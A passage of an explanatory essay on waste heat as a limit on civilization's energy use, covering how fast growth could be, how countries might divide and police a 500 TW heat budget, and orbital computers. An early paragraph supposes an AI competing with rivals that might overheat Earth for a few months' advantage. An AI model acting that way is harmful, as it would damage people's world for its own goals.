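A gain of only a few days therefore assumes extremely fast growth. Forethought thinks doubling times of days or weeks are a plausible upper limit on speed, based on how fast insects and rats reproduce. With the one-year doubling time it estimates for present technology, the gain could be ten years, and the temptation to ignore the heat would be much stronger.

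Whether that gain is worth the damage depends on the AI's goals and its rivals. An AI with no competitors could wait, because the Sun emits about five trillion times the power in the running example and Earth is a tiny part of what the AI could use. In a conflict, even a few months might decide the outcome. The participant who expected little gain also expected peace by then, because better technology would make agreements easier to negotiate and enforce, but this is a hopeful assumption about a period of very rapid change.

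Zhu and Zhu describe a milder version of the same temptation. On their "accelerationist" path, society treats any unused heat capacity as wasted computing and grows to just short of the limit. They reject halting growth as contrary to the nature of life, but that objection does not follow from thermodynamics, which sets no minimum on a civilization's energy use.

Judging by their record with greenhouse gases, people might not stop at a limit voluntarily. Human forcing is already more than three times the 500 TW budget, and it kept growing for decades after scientists warned of the consequences.

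### Sharing a heat budget

A heat budget is a shared resource, because heat released in one country warms all the others. Each extra terawatt of heat eventually raises the global temperature by about 0.0015 K. The computers' owner receives all the income from them, but the harm is spread across the world. If it falls evenly, a country with 4% of the world's people bears roughly 4% of it. Each country therefore has a reason to use more than its share, even if all of them would prefer that the world stay within the limit.

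Before anyone could enforce the budget, countries would have to agree on how much warming to tolerate and how to divide the power. Dividing 500 TW equally among 8.2 billion people would give each person 61 kW, more than six times what an average American uses now. A division based on present use would favour rich countries, and one based on land area would favour large, sparsely populated ones. The world now uses 20 TW, so nobody has to settle these questions yet.

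Inspectors would have to police the budget by counting power stations, fuel and data centers, because measuring the planet's temperature or energy balance would not work. Earth's energy imbalance is uncertain by about 170 TW either way, so a country could secretly release 100 TW without a clear sign in the global figure. The ocean also delays much of the warming by decades. Counting should be practical, since infrared satellites could detect plants releasing terawatts of heat.

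The rules would also have to count net added heat. A limit on electricity alone would treat a fission plant the same as solar panels on dark ground, although the plant adds twelve times as much heat per watt of electricity. Countries might seek credit for removing carbon dioxide or brightening land, and other countries would need to verify that the cooling lasted as long as the extra heat.

Waste heat is easier to control than carbon dioxide in one respect: a power station stops releasing heat as soon as it is switched off, while much of the carbon dioxide it emitted stays in the air for centuries. Limits on heat could therefore still work if they were enforced late, provided that the warming had not already melted ice sheets or caused other lasting damage. Zhu and Zhu fear that if enforcement failed, states with nowhere left to release heat would go to war over the remaining capacity.

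Any such agreement would have to cover computers in low orbit, because part of the infrared they emit reaches Earth. National regulators now license them one system at a time. The FCC approved SpaceX's million satellites over the objections of competitors and astronomers. SpaceX had argued in its filing that the main US law on environmental review does not apply to operations solely in space.
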